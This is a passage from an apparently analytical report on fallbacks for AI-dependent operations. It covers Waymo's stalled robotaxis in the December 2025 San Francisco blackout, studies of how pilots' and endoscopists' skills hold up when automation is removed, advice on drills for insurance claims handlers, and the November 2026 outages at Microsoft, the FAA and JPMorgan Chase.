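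Ordinary automation is a good fallback for the pumps themselves. A float switch can start them when the water in the tank falls to a set level and stop them when the tank is full. The company would lose whatever the AI saved by pumping when electricity was cheap, but the town would keep its water. If the switch also failed, a person could start and stop the pumps, and the hours of water in the tank would give them time to get there.

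Power grid operators have much less time. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and most grids can store only a small part of what their customers use. If a large power station disconnects and nothing replaces it quickly, other generators may disconnect to protect themselves, and the failure can spread. Operators can't react fast enough to prevent this by hand, so automatic equipment has to respond first, if necessary by cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Operators then bring in reserves and reconnect people over the following minutes and hours. Shutting down the whole grid would cause the blackout that the fallback is supposed to prevent, and restarting it could take days.

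The same 72-hour test would therefore mean different things in these places. A chemical company could reasonably decide not to run a column by hand if it tested the shutdown regularly and accepted that the column would stay idle until the AI was working again. A water company or grid operator has to be able to keep operating, so a three-day test may be too short.

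## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut

Shutting down a chemical plant can often make it safe, but a driverless car that stops when its software is unsure how to proceed may block an ambulance. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and driverless taxis stood at junctions waiting for remote staff to reply.

The taxis belong to Waymo, a sister company of Google. In February 2026 the company had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

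### Who may do what when a car needs help

Waymo's software drives the car. In an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote staff member, who answers it or suggests a path. Waymo described the limits of this role in a letter to a US senator (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The last row of the table comes from San Francisco's fire department.

| Who acts | What they may do | Limits |
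|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Drive on, wait, or pull over and park | It may not find a clear place to park |
| A remote agent in the US or the Philippines | Answer a question or suggest a path | Agents can't drive the car, and the software can reject their advice |
| The Event Response Team, senior agents in the US | Handle crashes, talk to police and arrange towing | They can make a stopped car creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training |
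| Waymo's roadside staff or a tow truck | Move the car by hand or tow it | They have to reach it through the traffic |
| Firefighters | Use hand signals, talk to Waymo through the car's speaker, then move the car if Waymo releases control | This takes them away from the emergency |

Waymo's remote staff usually reply within seconds, and the car's software resolves most questions before they answer. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. On 20 December, however, too few staff were available, and some cars kept waiting for a reply. In effect, these cars had reached an approval point with no time limit and no substitute approver.

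Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote staff member gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected the advice but followed it.

### What happened on 20 December

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's San Francisco customers. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. It sometimes also requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

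The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, and from city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which its cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
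| About 3pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53pm |
| About 5:55pm | Waymo suspends the service |
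| 6pm to 8pm | The city gets more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Suspending the service stopped new rides but left cars on the streets. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Some presumably had to cross more junctions with dark signals on the way. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, which supports his view.

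The later fallbacks were overloaded too. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut also increased calls to the fire department by 58%, so firefighters had less time to move cars. Having several fallbacks gives less protection if one event can overload them all.

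### How many cars were stuck

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was recorded as unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

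The number of stops overstates the problem in one way, because some were caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. However, a two-minute wait and a 40-minute one each count as one stop. Waymo would not tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Even if a high share of cars eventually drove on, any of them could still have seriously delayed an ambulance.

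The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, the cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. City staff say they undercounted because they were busy with the emergency. They recorded at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars, whereas Waymo knew of two. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

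### Why staffing for average demand fails

Suppose a driverless taxi company gets 1,000 requests an hour, and each takes an agent two minutes. The number of agents busy at any moment is, on average:

requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60 = 1,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 33

If the company has 40 agents on duty, it can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is plenty on a normal day. When cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests stays between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of hours. Only about one request in six has to wait, usually for less than half a minute.

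If a power cut affects 800 of the cars and demand rises to 5,000 requests an hour, the company needs 167 agents but still has 40. It could not have predicted this from the usual variation between hours, because the 800 cars all have the same problem at once.

At 5,000 requests an hour, each of the 800 cars needs help about every ten minutes, but 40 agents can answer each car only once every 40 minutes. Each car therefore drives for about eight minutes, then stands still for about 32. Once the queue has built up, roughly 650 cars are standing in the road at any moment. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. These cars block the street, whereas an insurer can leave a backlog of lost-bag claims in a database.

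Remote staff may not clear the jam by answering requests in the order they arrive. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If staff help the fifth car in a line, it still can't move until someone helps the first.

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received on 20 December, so nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation for that day. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The figures Waymo has published don't fully explain the backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a ten-second reply, 70 agents could have answered them all in 17 minutes. The requests may have arrived in a sharp peak, taken much longer than usual, or gone to a small group of agents. Waymo's agents can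 answer only the types of request they are certified for, so counting everyone on duty could exaggerate its capacity, much as counting adjusters who had no login would have exaggerated the home insurer's.

### More staff or fewer requests

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would be expensive, since the company in the example would need another 127 on every shift.

Waymo prefers to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they are less likely to ask for confirmation at a dark signal. If a similar change cut the example company's 5,000 requests to 500, 17 agents could handle them. Software also responds immediately, and the same update can serve 800 cars or 8,000.

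The 7,000 crossings are good evidence for this approach because they show that Waymo's cars could usually get through dark junctions. They don't show how many crossings involved an agent's help, or how safe the cars would be with fewer confirmations. But checks that leave hundreds of cars stopped in the road are also dangerous, so removing some checks could make the streets safer overall.

Better software can also make a company less prepared for surprises. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose routine requests at the example company fall by half and it cuts its agents from 40 to 20. It would look more efficient on ordinary days, but if some new event still produced 5,000 requests an hour, each car would get an answer only every 80 minutes.

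A cheaper precaution is to take cars off the road early. With 40 agents, the example company could support about 190 cars during the power cut, so it would need to park the other 610 while they could still move. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. A company could also treat a long wait for an agent as a lost connection, so that the car pulls over if it can. That wouldn't help a car already boxed in by traffic, which is another reason to park cars early.

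### What changed in 2026

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should help it suspend the service sooner. At a city hearing in March, it said it had also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by priority.

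Waymo was less willing to accept new obligations. In January it refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later, but told the state that the power cut raised no safety issues that new passenger-service rules should address. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as the software improves.

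San Francisco wanted the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would have to consult city agencies, test the plans with those agencies, and update the plans as their fleets grew. This is sensible because a plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000.

California's new rules deal mainly with communication. The state's DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and that local officials can electronically order cars out of an area. The rules also set training requirements for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

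The 30-second rule is a big improvement on a 53-minute call, but a quick answer doesn't ensure that the car is moved quickly. City staff first called Waymo at 5:28pm about the car blocking the ambulance, and at 5:55pm they were still asking when its field team would arrive. Electronic orders could help more, provided the cars can still move. On 20 December, the city twice messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area around the 5:32pm fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew.

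The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August approved the company's expansion into more of the state. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the December power cut. Commission staff rejected the objection as outside the scope of their review, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. Neither the commission nor the DMV appears to have set a minimum capacity for remote assistance.

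### Later incidents

Waymo suspended its San Francisco service again five days after the power cut because of a storm warning of flash floods and possible power cuts, according to a Slashdot summary of CNBC's reporting. It is unclear whether the company or a regulator made that decision, but a similar early suspension could have helped on 20 December.

During the Fourth of July fireworks, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and others blocked key streets, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that some had run out of battery. This was harder to handle than the power cut, because marking a blackout region or giving remote advice doesn't help a car with a flat battery. Somebody has to reach the car and move it, which is slow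 in a traffic jam. The mayor then asked the state to make companies prove, through tests and exercises, that they are ready for major events.

The freeway incidents in November differed because the cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A video had also shown one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in every market.

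None of these incidents tested the fix for dark signals. That would take another large power cut. But the freeway cases suggest that simply making the software more willing to proceed would be risky. It might keep cars from blocking ambulances at dark junctions, but it could also lead them to drive into closed construction zones and hit workers.

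## Whether pilots and endoscopists keep the skills a fallback needs

Waymo's remote staff answer questions from cars every day, so they were at least in practice when the power went out. If an insurer's AI agent assesses every claim, the human claims handlers may not have assessed one for a year. The closest measurements of what happens to the skills of people in that position come from airline pilots, who have flown with automation for decades, and endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

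### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 volunteer pilots from US airlines to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

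The pilots' hand skills, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls, had mostly lasted. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic guidance off, but when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. That difference could easily be chance.

Pilots did worst with the automation partly on. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while software controlled the engines and showed them where to steer, and two with all the automation off. A company that plans to keep part of its agent running during an outage should rehearse that arrangement too, because it may be harder to manage than working without the agent.

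The pilots' thinking skills had declined much more. Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer and its map, so the pilots had to work out their position from radio beacons and printed charts. All 16 had learned to do this in training, and none still practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
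| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

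The last test used faulty instruments, with the automatic warnings disabled. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed sensors failed, 15 pilots slowed enough to set off the stall warning, which means the wings are about to lose lift. Half of them set it off at least four times.

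Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better on any of these faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't prove that they had got worse. But its results fit a 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. Their hand skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and other thinking skills deteriorated significantly.

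Hand skills do benefit from practice, though. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach and landing using basic instruments. Their level of practice and training made a significant difference. The pilots also differed in experience, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from practice alone.

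Paying attention to the automation might preserve some thinking skills. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This doesn't show that closer attention would have helped. The researchers also doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails, a doubt Bainbridge raised in 1983.

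### Air France 447 and the rules on manual flying

The airspeed test resembled a real accident. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and left two surprised pilots in control, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One of them raised the nose, and within a minute the aircraft was stalling. The sensors soon recovered, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

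The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in January 2013 with a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The European regulator gave similar advice that year. Neither set a minimum number of hours of hand flying. Later in 2013, the FAA adopted a rule requiring simulator training in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and in recovering from a full stall. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, so the rule came too late to affect Casner's results.

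Older rules limit how long a pilot can go without flying. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Under the general US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in clear weather without passengers. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thought.

There is little evidence that these measures work. Haslbeck's study supports practice in general but didn't test any particular rule. A pilot who has made three landings in 90 days may still be unable to navigate without the computer, which is where Casner's pilots had the most trouble. The simulator rule is better targeted, because it makes pilots practise the failure that the Air France crew mishandled. It is much less clear whether it also prepares them for a failure they haven't rehearsed.

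### Detection rates at four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations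 at each centre after the change, when staff were still getting used to the software.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be slight or large. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

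Lack of practice is a poor explanation for this fall, because nearly half of the examinations after the AI was introduced were done without it, about 34 per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was helping. If they are right, the doctors had picked up a habit of waiting for a prompt, which may be quicker to correct than a lost skill.

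### Objections to the Polish study

The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after the AI arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. The most obvious change is workload, which rose from 795 to 1,382 examinations. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says busier doctors may have less time or be more tired. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

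Budzyń and colleagues have reasonable grounds for thinking that differences between the patients don't explain the fall in the detection rate. The later group included more men and more people under sedation, which would normally raise the rate. It was also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but they adjusted for age. They can't rule out workload, because they didn't adjust for it and had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

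The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% before it was introduced, yet a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their rate with it should have been higher. Workload or a change in patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined.

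In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work without AI. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods with it switched off. Separate measurement is a sound suggestion, but scheduled periods without AI may not be enough, because the Polish centres already had days with the AI off, and detection fell on those days.

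In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Follow-ups from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study. Two other studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

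Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

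| Doctors | When they worked without AI again | Rate before AI | Rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | After the AI had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen: 7 less experienced | After the AI had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained an average of 17 months' experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

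Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be true if the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies.

This difference matters a great deal for a fallback, because staff who use an agent until it fails are in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian result is more relevant to how they might perform some weeks into a long withdrawal. It is an average over about 174 examinations per experienced doctor, so it could hide a slump in the first few days.

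The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Overall, the evidence that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss of skill is weak. A temporary dip is plausible, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

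### When an assistant disappears without warning

Randomised experiments can rule out a change in workload as an explanation, though only on much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. After about a dozen problems, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone did three more alone.

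In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap may have come from the rule for excluding participants, which probably removed weaker people from the unaided group but not from the AI group.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone first. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. This gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

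People who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were keener to learn.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. The unaided group had also just practised on similar problems, so the gap may reflect the AI group's lack of practice rather than damage to a skill they already had. A claims handler who watches an agent all day also misses that kind of practice.

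*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it. An insurer should therefore record what each handler can do alone, because results achieved with the agent will make its fallback look stronger than it is.

### Staff who never learned the task

A lost skill is fairly simple to restore in principle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends reinstating the practice that AI displaced. But a new handler who has only ever approved an agent's proposals has no earlier skill to restore. Casner and colleagues similarly note that pilots' hand skills last if they are learned well to begin with, and that less training in them could invalidate the 2014 findings.

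New staff may also rely on AI the most. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones had stopped using the software. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, a company's dependence on AI will grow as its older staff retire.

Using AI while learning can help or hurt people's later performance without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later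 scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations. That is enough to lift an average person above about 61% of the comparison group, and most of the gain remained a week later.

The results of the two trials are more consistent on how outcomes varied with the way people used the AI. In the first, developers who handed the work to the AI scored lowest. In the second, people who asked for explanations gained most, and those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Liu's results on hints fit this pattern. In all three cases people chose their own approach, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

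The travel insurer could sensibly have new handlers assess claims by hand, with an experienced colleague checking their work, before they use the agent. Even at half the usual speed of 25 a day, they would assess 250 claims in four weeks. After that, they could ask the agent to explain a policy clause, but they should work out the payment first. The insurer shouldn't count them towards the fallback until they have met the standard alone.

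If nobody at the company can still do the task, someone from outside has to teach it. A retired assessor might be willing to, but the company needs to ask while some are still available. If nobody can teach it, the company has to rely on a fallback that doesn't depend on the missing skill, such as fixed rules or a safe stop.

### Risks written by a language model

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs but does not measure anyone's skills. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and asked it for up to five risks of using an agent for each task, which produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated 450 of the scenarios and found them plausible, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5.

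In about 21% of the scenarios, workers' abilities declined, and 97% of those scenarios involved an agent assisting a person instead of replacing them. Most described people who stop questioning or checking the agent's work, not people who lose manual skills.

La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares don't show how often the risks occur in real workplaces. The agreement with Bainbridge isn't independent evidence either, because a language model was probably trained on a lot of text that repeats her argument. The scenarios are more useful as prompts for a manager deciding what to test. La Malfa and colleagues also recommend regular skill assessments, which the studies of pilots and doctors support better than the scenarios do.

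### What to rehearse and how often

Casner's results suggest spending drill time on judgement. Handlers at the travel insurer will probably remember how to enter a payment, much as pilots remember how to tune a radio beacon, and a written procedure can remind them. Working out what a policy owes when the medical letter and the receipts disagree is more like navigating without the computer, so handlers should practise it, along with deciding what remains to be done on a half-finished claim.

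The faults should vary from drill to drill, because pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better when they met new ones. One drill might include a medical letter attached to the wrong claim, and another a policy limit that the agent had copied incorrectly. Some drills should also start without warning, as failures do. The Air France crew had about a minute to understand their situation. A handler has longer, but a hospital case still has to be settled within the hour.

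None of the studies here measured the skills of claims handlers or other office staff, so the right interval between drills is partly a guess. Pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated after four months without flying, and the US limit for instrument flying is six months. So the two full drills a year that AWS recommends look too few for staff who do no manual work in between. If the four handlers share the ten blind reassessments a day proposed earlier, each does about 12 a week, which is far more practice than drills would provide.

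Those reassessments can also show whether the handlers are getting worse, provided a senior colleague checks their answers. Suppose the handlers normally get 5% of claims wrong and together assess 200 claims over four weeks. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors, it will catch a doubling of the error rate to 10% about 86% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. Checking one handler that reliably would take 16 weeks. The Polish study similarly had too few examinations per doctor to tell reliably which doctors had declined.

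Practising on real cases with the AI off can harm the people involved. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose significantly with AI. If that is right, a patient examined without AI is slightly more likely to leave with an undetected growth. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer simulators help pilots maintain their thinking skills. The insurer can avoid harm more easily, because its handlers can practise by reassessing claims the agent has already decided, without making customers wait.

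## What businesses fell back on in the outages of November 2026

In a real outage, unlike a drill, an organisation can't choose the timing or what stays switched on. Many organisations had a real outage in mid-November 2026, when Microsoft's email, US air traffic control and the largest US bank all had serious failures within five days. Most of what broke was ordinary software and equipment, not AI, but people had to find other ways to do their work, as they would if they lost an agent.

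### The failures and their stated causes

| Date | What failed | Cause given by the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email and Teams, for about 24 hours | A software defect from July, exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | Radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of 22 US air traffic centres; no departures from 3:30pm to 8:15pm Eastern time | A flood of data on an old network |
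| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |

Microsoft's outage began with a defect in its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email. Under heavy load, the defect used up a server's processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines, where it does less damage. On 12 November, Teams switched its traffic to the gateways that carried email while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. If the work was spread evenly, each remaining server already had about 16% more to do before the Teams traffic arrived. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

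Teams' fallback had helped bring down email, much as Amazon's direct database queries once brought down its website. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers normally undo a faulty change, but this one was months old, so they had to write a new update. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the lost capacity to planned maintenance, although the company had first blamed an unrelated issue from the day before.

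The Federal Aviation Administration's network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris, which runs the network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in Arkansas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from that site and from a radar site in Texas. The FAA was still looking for the root cause when it made the statement. It has since halted new router installations, as Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.

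Chase said its bug was an isolated incident. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) also reports that officials and company leaders considered the three failures unrelated.

### Where AI was involved

Microsoft lists Copilot, its AI assistant, among the interrupted services. The company traces the failure to its gateways, so the models behind Copilot may have been working normally while users couldn't reach them, and switching Copilot to a different model would not have helped.

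Slater-Robins (2026) reports in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that the overlapping outages at the model providers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September lasted around two to three hours. The providers don't appear to have published counts of the users or requests affected, so the amount of work held up is unknown.

AI may also have contributed to the bank outages indirectly. It now finds security flaws so quickly that companies struggle to test all the fixes, and a rushed fix can break something else. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to an outage at the National Security Agency. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos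 model.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Chase, since a faulty patch is also a software bug. But a spokesperson's remark is weak evidence of what went wrong inside a particular bank. There is even less reason to blame AI for the other two failures. Microsoft said it had no indication that AI agents caused its outage, and the FAA's investigation centred on the router.

What a company can fall back on depends on what failed. If it loses only its model, staff can still do the agent's work with their usual email, files and payment software. If email fails, the agent may still run but receive nothing to work on. When a patch caused the fault, engineers may be able to remove the patch, but that reopens the security flaw it fixed.

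### What continued and what waited

| Work | What continued | What waited | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Deals by phone and fax | Confirmations, settlement and some complex trades | Checking what each side had agreed |
| Air traffic | About 3,500 flights already in the air, and emergency, police and military flights | Other departures | Crews and aircraft in the wrong places |
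| Payments | Transactions that didn't involve Chase | Some transactions that did | Delayed payments, and any that customers had sent twice |

Traders could still agree prices during the Microsoft outage, but the written confirmations that each side sends before any money or securities change hands piled up, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软服务宕机，金融圈退回了“传真机时代”* (2026). A London broker expected firms to become less willing to trade until automatic processing returned.

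People can handle far fewer messages by phone than by email. Eugene Koh, a sales trader in Singapore, said that something he could do in a second by email might take a few minutes by phone. At three minutes each, 100 calls would take one person five hours.

Traders had to check faxes carefully. In Butcher's *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes*, a junior trader in Hong Kong describes checking the expiry dates on faxed option trades two or three times. Kevin Rodgers, a former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank, recalled that typing errors in faxes used to cause wrong trades. His generation had handled faxes routinely, which the juniors had never needed to do. The Hong Kong trader also said that structured trades had stopped because nobody wanted to fax their complicated terms. Risk.net's *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading*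 (2026) likewise describes documents stuck in outboxes.

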